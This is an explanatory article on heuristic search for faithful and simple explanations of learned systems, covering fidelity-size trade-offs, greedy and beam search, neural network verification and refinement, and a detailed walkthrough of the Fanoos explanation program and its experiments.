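# Heuristic search for faithful and simple explanations of learned systems

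## What is searched, and what counts as faithful and simple

A learned system is a model that gets its behaviour from data or a reward signal rather than from hand-written rules. Neural networks are the familiar example, and a regression on past measurements is another. A large network has millions or billions of numerical parameters, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about when a controller will brake or why a classifier turns down a loan. People who need to know such things look instead for an abstraction, which is a simplified description of the system that keeps some distinctions and drops others. It might be a few if-then rules over the inputs, a decision tree, a smaller network, a subset of the network's own parts, or a short causal model. Computer scientists have worked on this problem on and off since at least the late 1980s (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020, *Fanoos*). Bayani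 and Mitsch's own program, also called Fanoos, describes a learned controller using named conditions such as low speed.

Every system has a vast number of abstractions, nearly all of them worthless, so a method needs a way to rank them. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an abstraction agrees with the system on stated inputs or interventions. Conciseness is how small the explanation is, measured in rules, features, components or variables. Improving one usually worsens the other. There are usually too many candidates to check one by one, so methods use heuristic search, which examines candidates in an order set by a rule of thumb and isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

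### The constrained problem

Write f for the system and a for a candidate abstraction. The common task is then:

minimise complexity(a) subject to fidelity(a, f) ≥ τ

Here τ is the lowest fidelity that the user will accept. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses error instead and defines the task as finding the minimum complexity of any explanation whose error is at most δ. The reverse problem is to find the minimum error of any explanation whose complexity is at most k. Rao proves that both problems describe the same trade-off, since an explanation with complexity at most k can have error at most δ exactly when k is at least the minimum complexity for δ.

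For example, suppose a toy loan system has three yes-or-no inputs: x1 (the applicant has an income), x2 (savings) and x3 (a guarantor). It approves a loan when f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3) is true, so three of the eight possible applicants get a loan. Here, a formula's complexity is the number of variables in it, and its fidelity is the share of the eight applicants on whom it agrees with f.

| Candidate | Variables | Agreement with f | Fidelity |
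|---|---|---|---|
| always no | 0 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| x1 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| x2 OR x3 | 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| x1 AND x2 | 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3) | 3 | 8 of 8 | 1 |

"Always no" is wrong for the three approvals. "x1" is wrong for one applicant, who has an income but neither savings nor a guarantor. At τ = 0.6 the best explanation is "always no", because it passes and no explanation can be smaller. At τ = 0.85 "always no" fails and the best explanation is "x1". At τ = 1 only the full formula passes. The best explanation changes with τ even though f stays the same, so "the best explanation of f" is undefined until someone fixes τ. The result at τ = 0.6 also shows a risk of low thresholds, since "always no" mentions no input and passes only because f refuses most applicants.

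Some papers replace the threshold with a penalty on size. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) combines fidelity and size in one objective, with a weight λ on size. If the objective is the error rate plus λ times the number of variables, and lower is better, then in the loan example "always no" scores 3/8, "x1" scores 1/8 + λ, and the full formula scores 3λ. The full formula is best when λ is below 1/16, "x1" is best between 1/16 and 1/4, and "always no" is best above that. The threshold gives the same three answers, but this is partly luck. A two-variable candidate with an error of 0.1 would be the right answer at τ = 0.9, but no value of λ would select it, because "x1" or the full formula would always score lower. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026), which is about copying a model through queries alone, keeps a constraint but makes it relative, requiring the copy to come within ε of the best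 fidelity that any copy of its type could reach.

All of these versions depend on which inputs count. If every applicant has an income, only four of the eight cases occur. "Always yes" is then right on three of the four and becomes the best explanation at τ = 0.6, the opposite of the earlier answer, while "x2 OR x3" is right on all four using two variables. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, found the same dependence in a network trained on a two-dimensional toy dataset. They fitted a surrogate (a simple model trained to reproduce the system's outputs) inside circles of different sizes around one input. The surrogate's weight on the first feature was positive in the widest circle and negative in smaller ones. Fidelity rose as the circle first shrank, so the narrower explanation is more accurate but covers fewer inputs.

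### How a search moves

Three binary inputs allow 256 different yes-or-no functions, but ten allow 2^1024, which is too many to list. A search needs a set of candidates, moves that turn one candidate into another, a score that ranks them, and a rule for stopping. Finding the optimum is intractable for many of these problems, so most methods use greedy search, which repeatedly takes whichever single step looks best and does not undo it later.

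Greedy addition starts from the smallest candidate and adds one element at a time. On the loan system, it starts with "always no" and adds x1, which raises agreement from five inputs to seven. No formula on two variables agrees with f on more than seven inputs, so a search that halts when the score stops rising stops at "x1", even if the user asked for τ = 1. A stopping rule that allows steps that don't raise the score would let the search pass through "x1 AND x2" and reach the full formula.

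Greedy deletion instead starts from a large, faithful candidate and drops one element at a time as long as the result remains faithful. With τ = 0.85, it can drop x3 from the full formula and then x2, since the formula still agrees on seven of eight inputs after each step. Dropping x1 would leave a constant answer, which agrees on at most five, so the search ends at "x1". When deletion ends, no single remaining element can be dropped, but a quite different and smaller candidate may still exist.

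Greedy addition and greedy deletion make different mistakes. Suppose a description must cover six situations, and three conditions are available. A holds in situations 1 to 4, B in 1, 2 and 5, and C in 3, 4 and 6. Addition picks A first because it covers the most situations, and then needs both B and C to cover 5 and 6, although B and C alone would cover all six. Deletion starts with all three conditions and finds that pair, because A is the only one it can remove without leaving a situation uncovered. If there is also a condition D that holds in all six situations, addition picks D and stops, while deletion may remove D early and end up with two conditions where one was enough. Bayani and Mitsch use a greedy cover by addition to build the descriptions in Fanoos.

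Beam search reduces the risk of committing to a bad first step by keeping the w best partial candidates at each stage, extending all of them, and again keeping the best w. With A, B and C available and w = 2, it keeps A and one of the other two, then finds the pair B and C in the next round. A larger w requires more computation, and the search can still miss the best solution if that solution's start ranks just below the top w.

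### Sampling, proof and intervention

Claims that an explanation is faithful can rest on quite different kinds of evidence. The easiest to gather comes from sampling inputs, running the system and the abstraction on each, and counting how often they agree. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give estimators of this sort. If a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", then what they call sufficiency is the probability that another photograph with a zebra gets the same label. This probability depends on where the photographs come from, and they point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser might safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

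Samples can only bound how often the abstraction and the learned system disagree. If 300 independent draws show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate is unlikely to exceed 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. The abstraction may still be badly wrong on some input. Rao separates expected error, an average over some distribution, from worst-case error, the largest gap on any input. A bound on worst-case error also bounds expected error, but not vice versa.

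Proving that a region contains no exceptions is the job of a program called a verifier, which searches for such a proof. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can prove a network correct at recognising cats, because nobody can define the task mathematically. But it is possible to prove narrower properties, such as that a robot stays below a speed limit. An explanation can supply such a property. For example, "Without an income, the answer is no" is a statement about f that four checks can prove or disprove. When the inputs are real numbers, the region holds infinitely many points, so the verifier has to reason about all of them at once.

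The rules of the yearly verification contest, described in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, are fairly representative of the task. A verifier receives a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. It may report that the property holds, report that the property fails and give an input that breaks it, or return no answer. A correct answer of either sort earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it always reaches an answer in finite time.

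Even a sound proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones. The contest's organisers re-ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the results for cases very close to the boundary can still change with the details of the arithmetic.

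Checking a network's inputs and outputs, whether by sampling or proof, does not show how it computes those outputs. One network might compute f by first computing h = (x2 OR x3) and then x1 AND h. Another might compute u = (x1 AND x2) and v = (x1 AND x3), and then u OR v. The two networks agree on all eight inputs, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. They can be distinguished by intervention, which means overwriting an internal value while the network runs and observing the output. For an applicant with no income, savings or guarantor, setting h to "yes" in the first network leaves the output at "no", while setting u to "yes" in the second changes it to "yes". An explanation that describes an intermediate step "savings or guarantor" is therefore faithful to the first network but not to the second.

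The literature uses "fidelity" in both senses. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022) uses it to mean a surrogate's accuracy at predicting the system's outputs, while *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as capturing the model's true decision-making process. The two networks above show that an abstraction can predict a system's outputs perfectly without capturing its decision-making process.

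### Over-approximation and refinement

Verifiers often prove properties of a network by deliberately over-approximating its outputs, which means computing a range that contains every output the network can produce for a given set of inputs, and possibly others. Suppose a small network computes two hidden values, each equal to its input x, and outputs their difference. For x between 0 and 1, the true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges records [0, 1] for each hidden value and so gets [−1, 1] for the output. If the whole range satisfies a property, the network does too, but if part of the range violates it, the verifier can't tell whether the network does. Here it cannot prove that the output never exceeds 0.5, although this is true. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses the term "spurious counterexample"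 for an input that seems to violate the property under the approximation but does not when run through the real network.

Refinement solves this problem by adding detail to the abstraction where it is too coarse to settle the question. If we split the input range in half at 0.5, the same calculation gives [−0.5, 0.5] for each half, which is narrow enough to complete the proof.

Choosing where to refine is itself a search problem. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated the choice for hardware designs and other systems with finitely many states. In its example, a traffic light cycles through red, green and yellow, and the goal is to prove that it always returns to red. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can now lead to "go", and the checker reports a run that stays in "go"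 forever. The method replays this run on the real light, which can spend two steps in "go" but not three. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and the method splits "go" where the replay failed. It repeats this process until it either proves the property on the abstract model, in which case the property also holds for the real system, or finds a counterexample that the real system can reproduce.

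A merged state can usually be split in many ways. The best split is the coarsest one that removes the false alarm, because it keeps the model small. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case), so they use a fast heuristic to find a good split that may not be the coarsest. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which their earlier tools could not handle, the method found a subtle error after three refinement steps. This is a single industrial case, though an impressive one for its time.

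*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies the loop to networks by merging neurons instead of states. A spurious counterexample then guides which merged neuron to split. One heuristic in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) is to look for an original neuron whose value on the counterexample differs a lot from that of the merged neuron replacing it.

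### Size and understanding

Fidelity has definitions that a computer can check. Measures of conciseness are less satisfactory, because users want an explanation they can understand, and size is only a proxy for that. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the cognitive effort an explanation demands, but find that the formulas in use measure various notions of size. How much size matters also depends on the reader. A loan applicant, they observe, may want a short list of things to change, while a scientist studying protein interactions may gladly work through a long one to avoid missing anything.

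Counts also depend on the vocabulary. If the bank already has a word, "backed", for an applicant with savings or a guarantor, the full loan formula becomes "income AND backed" and shrinks from three variables to two, though its content is the same. Comparing across formats is harder still, because there is no agreed way to convert between the depth of a decision tree and the number of weights in a linear model. Rao offers a universal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and treats it as the mental resources needed to understand that function. This seems hasty, because some very short programs are very hard to follow. The measure is also uncomputable in general, and changing the programming language can shift it by up to a constant, which is negligible for a huge program but could easily exceed the length of a three-variable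 rule.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, go further and argue that something counts as an explanation only relative to a hearer. Telling a rejected applicant that the algorithm returned "no" gives her a short reason, but it does not help her see how the decision came about or what to do next. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it fits the loan example, where the search at τ = 0.6 returns "always no", which is as concise as an explanation can be. They also observe that the trees and rules people extract from neural networks often take a fair amount of technical expertise to read.

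## Fanoos: describing a controller with boxes and named conditions

A program that explains a system at only one level of detail won't suit every user. Bayani and Mitsch, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, give the example of a self-driving car. A passenger who asks what the car does when it detects a person ahead probably wants to hear that it brakes at low speed and swerves at high speed. An engineer checking the motors may want the exact commands for a precisely specified scene. The same engineer may need both kinds of answer for different tasks. Bayani and Mitsch wrote Fanoos (Farsi for "lantern") to let users move between such levels. They released the first version in June 2020 and presented it in January 2022 at VMCAI, a conference on program verification.

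Fanoos takes a question about a learned system, finds regions where the answer could lie, and searches a list of named conditions for a combination that describes those regions. Users who dislike the description can ask for a more or less abstract one. Bayani and Mitsch's main example is a neural network that balances a pole made of two hinged segments on a moving cart. The network takes seven numbers as input, including the cart's position, the angles of the segments and how fast these are changing. It outputs a torque and an estimate of how good the current situation is.

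### Questions and vocabulary

Before anyone can ask Fanoos a question, someone has to specify the inputs and outputs, the range of each input, and the predicates Fanoos may use. A predicate is a named condition on these variables, such as "speed is low". People can write predicates by hand, generate them with a program, or derive them from data, for example by defining "high" as the top 10% of recorded values. Users can add their own.

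A question combines predicates with "and" and "or", and comes in one of three forms:

| Form | What the question may mention | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| When do you …? | outputs | inputs that could cause it |
| What do you do when …? | inputs | outputs that could follow |
| What are the circumstances in which …? | both | combinations of inputs and outputs |

Fanoos answers a "when do you" question, such as "When do you move at high speed?", with a solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables can satisfy a logical formula. Adding "usually" to a question makes Fanoos rely on random sampling instead. The solver needs each predicate written as a formula, while sampling only requires a way to test whether the predicate is true at a given point.

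### Boxes and how they pass through a network

Fanoos divides the input space into boxes. A box gives an interval for each variable, so with two inputs it is a rectangle. The program starts by cutting every input's range in half, which produces 2^n boxes for n inputs, or 128 for the pole controller. For each box, it then computes a second box that contains every output the network could produce from inputs in the first.

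Fanoos computes output intervals one unit at a time. A unit in an ordinary feed-forward network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. If the activation function never decreases, the unit's output is smallest when the weighted sum is smallest. To find that minimum, Fanoos takes the lower end of each input interval with a positive weight and the upper end of each interval with a negative weight. Swapping the ends gives the largest output. The resulting intervals become the inputs to the next layer.

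For example, take a made-up controller with an angle a and a speed v. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, 2a − v + 0.5)

h2 = max(0, a + v)

torque = 2·h1 − h2

Suppose a lies in [0, 0.5] and v in [0.5, 1]. The weighted sum in h1 is smallest at a = 0 and v = 1, where it equals −0.5, so h1 is 0. It is largest at a = 0.5 and v = 0.5, where it equals 1. The interval for h1 is therefore [0, 1], and the same method gives [0.5, 1.5] for h2. The torque therefore lies between 2·0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and 2·1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

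The torque's true range is narrower, from −1.25 to 1. A torque of 1.5 would require both h1 = 1, which happens only when a = 0.5, and h2 = 0.5, which happens only when a = 0. Tracking only ranges loses this connection between the hidden units, as in the earlier example of over-approximation. More complicated shapes could preserve some of it, but Bayani and Mitsch chose boxes because they are easier to manipulate and to check for membership. Their method assumes that signals pass through the network once, from input to output. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, would need a more complex analysis.

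### Splitting boxes

Suppose a user asks when the torque exceeds 1.2. The correct answer is never, but the interval [−1.5, 1.5] includes values above 1.2. Fanoos uses the solver to check whether any point in the input box, paired with any point in the output box, could satisfy the condition in the question. If no pair could, Fanoos discards the input box. If some pair could and the input box is already at the minimum size, Fanoos keeps it. For larger boxes, it checks whether every pair satisfies the condition. If so, it keeps the whole box and cuts it into small pieces without checking them further. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats these checks on each part.

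In the torque example, Fanoos might cut the box at a = 0.25. For smaller angles the torque interval is [−1.25, 0.5], so Fanoos can safely discard this half. For larger angles the interval is [−1.5, 1.25], which still extends past 1.2. Two more cuts, one on each input, would be enough to rule out this half as well. But if this half is already at the minimum size, Fanoos keeps it, and the answer includes inputs for which the torque never exceeds 1.

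Fanoos always cuts the longest side of a box, measured as a fraction of that variable's full range. Without this scaling it would have to compare quantities like 20 millimetres and 20 radians. It cuts the side in half with probability 0.8 and into thirds with probability 0.2, which Bayani and Mitsch chose to balance speed against variety in the boxes. It stops when the longest side is at most a fraction ε of the full range, where ε is set by the user at the start of the conversation. With ε = 1/8 and only halving, each range ends up in eight pieces, so seven inputs could produce about 2.1 million boxes. The program avoids most of this work whenever it can discard a large box early.

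Bayani and Mitsch call this procedure "CEGAR-like", after the counterexample-guided refinement of Clarke and colleagues. That method uses the failed counterexample to determine how to split a state, but Fanoos splits each box based only on the lengths of its sides. This is simple and works with any network that the box calculation can handle, but it can waste computation because it cuts the range of an input that has no effect on the output about as often as that of one that matters.

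### Merging boxes

After splitting, Fanoos may merge some of the remaining boxes, especially when the user has asked for a more abstract answer. Boxes can merge only if together they fill a larger box, within a small tolerance. For example, with a tolerance of 0.02, the box [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] can merge with the box above it, [0, 0.49] × [0.5, 1], to form [0, 0.5] × [0, 1]. This adds an area of 0.005 that neither box contained. Merging can therefore add irrelevant cases to the answer, but it can't remove relevant ones.

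Another way to get larger boxes is to repeat the analysis with a larger ε, but this may lose more detail than merging. Suppose the relevant inputs fill three quarters of a square. An analysis that treats the square as one box has to include the irrelevant quarter. If Fanoos first finds the three quarters as separate boxes and then merges two of them, it gets a larger box and still leaves the irrelevant quarter out.

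Finding the best way to merge boxes is NP-hard, so Bayani and Mitsch use a roughly greedy method. They speed it up with hand-written shortcuts, such as looking for boxes that share corners, and limit its computation.

### Finding words for the boxes

Fanoos now has to describe its set of boxes. It describes the input boxes for a "when do you" question, the output boxes for a "what do you do when" question, and both together for a question about circumstances. For each box, it looks for predicates that are true everywhere inside. It first tests each predicate at one random point in the box, since a single failure is enough to reject the predicate, and calls the slower solver only for those that pass.

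Many of the surviving predicates may fit the box loosely. If a box covers speeds from 0 to 10, then "speed is below 200" is true but not very informative. To find the tighter predicates, Fanoos samples points just outside the box, then further out, until at least one predicate fails. It keeps only the predicates that fail at that distance. "Speed is below 12" would fail long before "speed is below 200", so Fanoos would keep only the former.

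If every predicate still holds at the largest distance Fanoos samples, it usually rejects them all and creates a new predicate that lists the ranges of the variables, such as "x is between 0.25 and 0.75, and y is between 0 and 0.5". Bayani and Mitsch wanted to keep a few awkward boxes from adding very vague conditions that would hide more useful detail about other boxes. When the user has asked for a more abstract answer, the settings may allow Fanoos to use the vague predicates. If no predicate is true of the whole box, Fanoos has to list the ranges.

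The next step is to choose a set of predicates that describes all the boxes. Fanoos builds this set greedily, adding the predicate with the highest score each time. A variable is open in a box until the set contains a predicate that is true of the box and mentions that variable. The score of a predicate p is then:

μ(p) = the number of boxes for which p is a candidate and mentions at least one open variable

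Here a predicate p is a candidate for a box if Fanoos kept it after sampling outside that box. The program recalculates the scores after every choice and stops when no remaining predicate scores above zero. When several predicates tie for the highest score, the formula alone doesn't determine which comes first.

The resulting set can contain predicates that later choices have made unnecessary. Fanoos therefore builds a second cover, using only predicates from the first one. This time a predicate is a candidate for every box where it is true, even if a tighter one was available there.

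For example, suppose there is one input x and three boxes, [0, 0.125], [0.125, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.5]. The predicates are "very low", meaning at most 0.25, and "low", meaning at most 0.5. Sampling outside the boxes leaves "very low" as the only candidate for each of the two lower boxes, because it fails sooner than "low" as the samples move upwards. "Low" is the only candidate for the third box. In the first cover, "very low" scores 2 and "low" scores 1, so Fanoos picks "very low" and then adds "low" for the third box. In the second cover, "low" scores 3 because it is true of every box. Once Fanoos has chosen it, x is no longer open anywhere, so "very low" scores 0 and is dropped. The final description is "x is low", which matches the three boxes exactly.

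Fanoos then turns the second cover into an OR of ANDs. For each box, it joins the chosen predicates that are true of that box with "and", then it joins these combinations with "or". It uses the solver to remove any combination that the rest of the answer already covers. This check is needed because two combinations may together cover a box that neither covers alone, which the two covers can't detect. Fanoos also tries to merge any remaining lists of ranges.

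### A worked cover

Suppose a "when do you" question leaves these three boxes, with x as the first variable and y as the second:

b1 = [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5]

b2 = [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1]

b3 = [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1]

Together they form an L-shape that fills the unit square except its lower right quarter. The predicates are "x low" and "y low", meaning at most 0.5, and "x high" and "y high", meaning at least 0.5. Box b1 satisfies "x low" and "y low", b2 satisfies "x low" and "y high", and b3 satisfies "x high" and "y high". Each of these predicates fails just outside its box in some direction, so with enough samples Fanoos keeps them all.

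At the start, both variables are open in every box. "x low" scores 2, because it is a candidate for b1 and b2, and "y high" scores 2 because of b2 and b3. The other two predicates score 1 each. Suppose that Fanoos breaks the tie by choosing "x low". This closes x in b1 and b2, but "y high" still scores 2, because y remains open in b2 and b3. The full run is:

| Round | x low | x high | y low | y high | Choice |
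|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | x low, after a tie |
| 2 | chosen | 1 | 1 | 2 | y high |
| 3 | chosen | 1 | 1 | chosen | x high, after a tie |
| 4 | chosen | chosen | 1 | chosen | y low |

In round 3, y is still open in b1 and x is still open in b3, so "y low" and "x high" each have one box left to describe. After round 4 nothing is open. Starting with "y high" would lead to the same four predicates. The second cover also keeps all four, since each one was already a candidate for every box where it is true. The answer has three lines:

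- x low and y low
- x low and y high
- x high and y high

None of the lines makes another unnecessary, because each describes a different quarter of the square.

Now suppose Fanoos merges b1 and b2 before it looks for words. They share a full side, so they form the box [0, 0.5] × [0, 1]. This box contains both low and high values of y, so "x low" is the only predicate true throughout. Box b3 still has "x high" and "y high". In the first round these three predicates score 1 each and "y low" scores 0. Fanoos chooses the three in some order, and the answer becomes:

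- x low
- x high and y high

The new answer covers the same area with three predicate mentions instead of six. But the result depends on which boxes merge. Merging b2 and b3 instead would give "y high, or x low and y low", which is equally accurate and short.

An even shorter description, "x low or y high", covers exactly the same L-shape with two mentions, and Fanoos chose these two predicates in the first two rounds. It kept going because μ rewards predicates for closing variables as well as for reaching new boxes. With a score that counted only boxes without any predicate, it would have stopped after round 2. The final check doesn't find the shorter version because it only removes whole lines, and "x high and y high" is still needed. Removing just "x high" from this line would not change the area covered.

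This preference for specific answers is deliberate. With seven inputs, describing each box only by the cart's position would often be too vague to help. Bayani and Mitsch say that the first cover need not be even approximately minimal. If an explanation is too long, the user can ask for another.

### Searching through the user's requests

After each answer, the user can ask for a more abstract or less abstract one. Bayani and Mitsch treat this as a second heuristic search, whose candidates are program states. A state contains the question, the current boxes, the conversation history, and settings such as ε, the tolerance for merging, and the distances at which to sample outside a box. An operator turns one state into another, often by changing settings and recomputing the boxes. Fanoos then produces a new description.

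*A Learning-Based Method for Automatic Operator Selection in the Fanoos XAI System* (2022) counts 101 operators in the program. Some adjust parameters, others restrict which predicates may appear, and a few have special purposes. The paper compares the process to searching a binary tree, where each request for more or less abstraction leads from one state to a child state. Unlike an ordinary binary search, though, Fanoos has no sorted list of candidates from which each answer rules out about half. A request for less abstraction followed by one for more also doesn't necessarily lead back to the original description.

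It therefore helps that the user can also return to an earlier state and try a different path. Another operator regenerates the answer without a predicate the user has chosen to exclude. A more advanced operator learns from past conversations which predicates to leave out, but Bayani and Mitsch made it optional and did not use it in their experiments.

The Fanoos paper includes a sample conversation about the pole controller. The user sets ε to 0.125 and asks when the network usually outputs a low torque together with a high estimate of the situation's value. Fanoos returns six lines with one condition each, and the top one is that the cart's position is near normal. When the user asks for less abstraction, Fanoos returns 18 lines, the first of which joins six conditions on the cart and the two segments. The user's second question is when the torque is large while the lower segment is turning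 slowly. The first answer has 32 lines. When the user asks for more abstraction, Fanoos returns three, beginning with "pole 2 not near target position".

Fanoos has no list of which words are abstract. Bayani and Mitsch don't define abstractness formally, and they think of it as a varied set of relations, including that between a part and a whole. Their program relies on predicates having definite meanings. A box covering x from 0 to 0.25 satisfies both "very low" and "low", while one covering 0 to 0.5 satisfies only "low". When the boxes grow, the narrower predicates stop being true of them, so broader ones take their place without anyone labeling predicates as abstract. Experts could supply such labels, but Bayani and Mitsch withheld them from the program to test its answers against them.

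This avoids a lot of manual work, but it assumes that broader conditions are more abstract. That is plausible for "low" and "very low", but less so for "x is below 0.93" and "the pole is about to fall". The first may hold in far more situations, but most people would probably call the second more abstract. How well the method works therefore depends on the predicates people supply. One answer can also mix levels of abstraction. Bayani and Mitsch see this as an advantage, and compare it to saying that one house and a six-metre patch on another both need painting.

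### What an answer guarantees

For questions without "usually", Fanoos guarantees that if an input in the stated range makes the network do what the user asked about, that input satisfies at least one line of the answer. This is because the starting boxes cover the whole input range, and every output box contains all the outputs that the network can produce from its input box. Fanoos discards a box only when the solver has proved that it contains nothing relevant to the question. Merging boxes never removes any area, and the final description covers every box that remains.

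The answer may still include irrelevant cases. This can happen when an output box is too large, as in the torque example, or when the program reaches the minimum box size before it can separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. The tolerance for merging can add more irrelevant cases, and so can the predicates, which must be true everywhere inside a box but may also be true far outside it.

If Fanoos answers "When is the torque high?" with "the speed is high", it means that the torque is high only if the speed is high; a high speed does not guarantee a high torque. In the torque example above, the torque never exceeded 1.2, but a coarse analysis would still have answered "When does the torque exceed 1.2?" with a description of some inputs.

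A negative result is stronger than a positive one. If Fanoos finds no boxes, the network never does what the user asked about within the input range. If no line of the answer includes a situation with a person ahead, an engineer can conclude that the behaviour never occurs with a person ahead. If a line does include such a situation, she has to ask a finer question or look for an actual example to find out whether the behaviour occurs there. The guarantee holds only within the input range declared at the start.

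Fanoos prints two numbers with each line of a description. The first is roughly the share of the boxes' total volume that only this line covers, and the second also includes volume that other lines cover. For "cart position near normal" in the sample conversation, these were 46% and 61%. Bayani and Mitsch compare the numbers to recall, the share of relevant cases that a description captures. Neither number measures how many irrelevant cases the line also covers. To measure that, the program would have to calculate how much of the whole space satisfies the line, which they say would take considerable extra computation. Volume also differs from frequency, so a line that covers 61% of the volume may describe situations that the controller almost never meets.

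Fanoos can give this guarantee because it uses the network's weights to analyse every point in a box. Bayani and Mitsch point out that a surrogate fitted to samples of the network's behaviour can't, because it is fitted without any information from inputs that weren't sampled.

Fanoos does not give this guarantee for questions with "usually". It keeps a box only if random sampling finds at least one point that satisfies the question. If 1% of a box satisfies the question, 100 independent samples will all miss that part about 37% of the time, and Fanoos will then discard the box. If a sample does hit that part, Fanoos keeps the whole box, including the 99% that does not satisfy the question. The word "usually" is therefore slightly misleading, because the behaviour need not be common in the regions that the answer describes.

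Bayani and Mitsch had good reason to include these questions, because a formal check has to account for every point, including ones that make no practical difference. In the worked cover, "x high" meant at least 0.5, so it was true throughout b3. If it had meant strictly more than 0.5, the solver would have rejected it, because the left edge of b3 lies at exactly 0.5. That edge has no area, so a random sample would almost never land on it. With sampling, Fanoos would accept "x high" and describe the box in the words a person would probably use.

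## What the Fanoos experiments tested

Bayani and Mitsch tested whether Fanoos's descriptions become more or less abstract when a user asks for that change. They ran the program on two learned systems, the pole controller and a statistical model of a computer's workload. A script simulated the user, and they compared each answer with the one before it.

### The two systems

The pole controller came from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Only the cart has a motor, so the network has to keep both segments upright by moving the cart. This is much harder than balancing a single pole because linked pendulums can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different movements later.

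Bayani and Mitsch set the range of each input by taking roughly the 5th to 95th percentiles of its values in simulated runs. They then widened the range so that Fanoos would cover rare situations, including some that may never have occurred in training. For example, training runs ended whenever the tip of the upper segment fell below a certain height, but the owner of a real machine might want to know whether the controller at least tries to recover from there.

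The second system is a polynomial regression. It takes five measurements of a computer's activity, such as the amount of free memory, and predicts three others. Each prediction is a weighted sum of 56 terms: a constant, the five inputs, and all their products up to degree three (such as x²y). Bayani and Mitsch chose degree three because it did better than degrees one, two and four on a held-out tenth of the data, with an accuracy above 90%. Anyone can read the model's 168 weights, and a large one may hint that an input matters. But each input appears in many terms, so it's hard to tell from the weights how the predictions change across the input range.

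Each system had its own library of predicates. The pendulum's library included levels of a single variable ("x near normal levels"), sizes regardless of sign ("output torque high magnitude"), directions ("pole 2 turning clockwise") and looser conditions such as "pole 2 not near target position". The full definitions are in the published code.

### Scripted conversations

For each test, a script randomly chose a system and a question type. It then built a question from random predicates, joining up to four alternatives with "or" and up to four conditions within each alternative with "and". The conditions had to differ from one another and suit the question type, but the resulting question did not have to be one an engineer would ask.

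After the first answer, the conversation followed one of four scripts. Two started from a coarse analysis, with ε (the minimum box size, as a fraction of each range) at 0.25 or 0.20, followed by a request for less abstraction and then one for more. The other two started from a finer analysis, with ε at 0.125 or 0.10, and had the same requests in the opposite order. Bayani and Mitsch ran over 130 conversations. Each had two requests, for a total of about 260, or around 65 for each combination of system and direction if the random choices split them evenly.

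The second request always reversed the first, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone asks for more detail twice in a row, as an engineer trying to locate a fault probably would.

### How the answers changed

The measurements cover the boxes, the structure of the description and the words in it. For each request, Bayani and Mitsch subtracted the value before it from the value after it, and they report the median of these differences:

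| Median change in | CPU, less abstract | CPU, more abstract | Pendulum, less abstract | Pendulum, more abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | +8417.5 | −8678 | +2 | −16 |
| Total volume of the boxes | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.168 | +0.166 |
| Lines in the answer | +7 | −7.5 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Lines that join several conditions | +1 | −2 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Distinct named predicates | +1 | −1 | +1 | −4.5 |
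| Lists of ranges | +2 | −2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Volumes are fractions of the whole input space. The values in every row changed in the requested direction. When the script asked for more abstraction, Fanoos typically used fewer, larger boxes and gave a shorter answer with fewer bare lists of numbers. Requests for less abstraction had the opposite effect.

The box measurements are weak evidence by themselves, because many operators work by changing ε and recomputing the boxes. They mostly confirm that the program works as intended. The changes in the descriptions are more informative, because the program chooses the words in a separate step that could have cancelled the effect.

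A median also doesn't measure how often Fanoos changed an answer in the wrong direction. The median change for requests for more detail on the pendulum was +2 lines, so nearly half of those requests could have left the answer the same length or made it shorter. Typical changes were also much smaller than in the sample conversation, where one request removed 29 lines.

Successive answers had few predicates in common. Bayani and Mitsch measured this with two standard scores. The Jaccard score divides the number of predicates that two answers share by the number that appear in either, while the overlap coefficient divides it by the number in the answer with fewer predicates. For the pendulum, the medians were 0.056 and 0.25, whether the user asked for more or less abstraction. An answer with 4 predicates followed by one with 15 would give these scores if they shared only one. The CPU answers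 shared more, with Jaccard scores of 0.106 after requests for less abstraction and 0.211 after requests for more, and overlap coefficients of 0.5 and 0.714 respectively.

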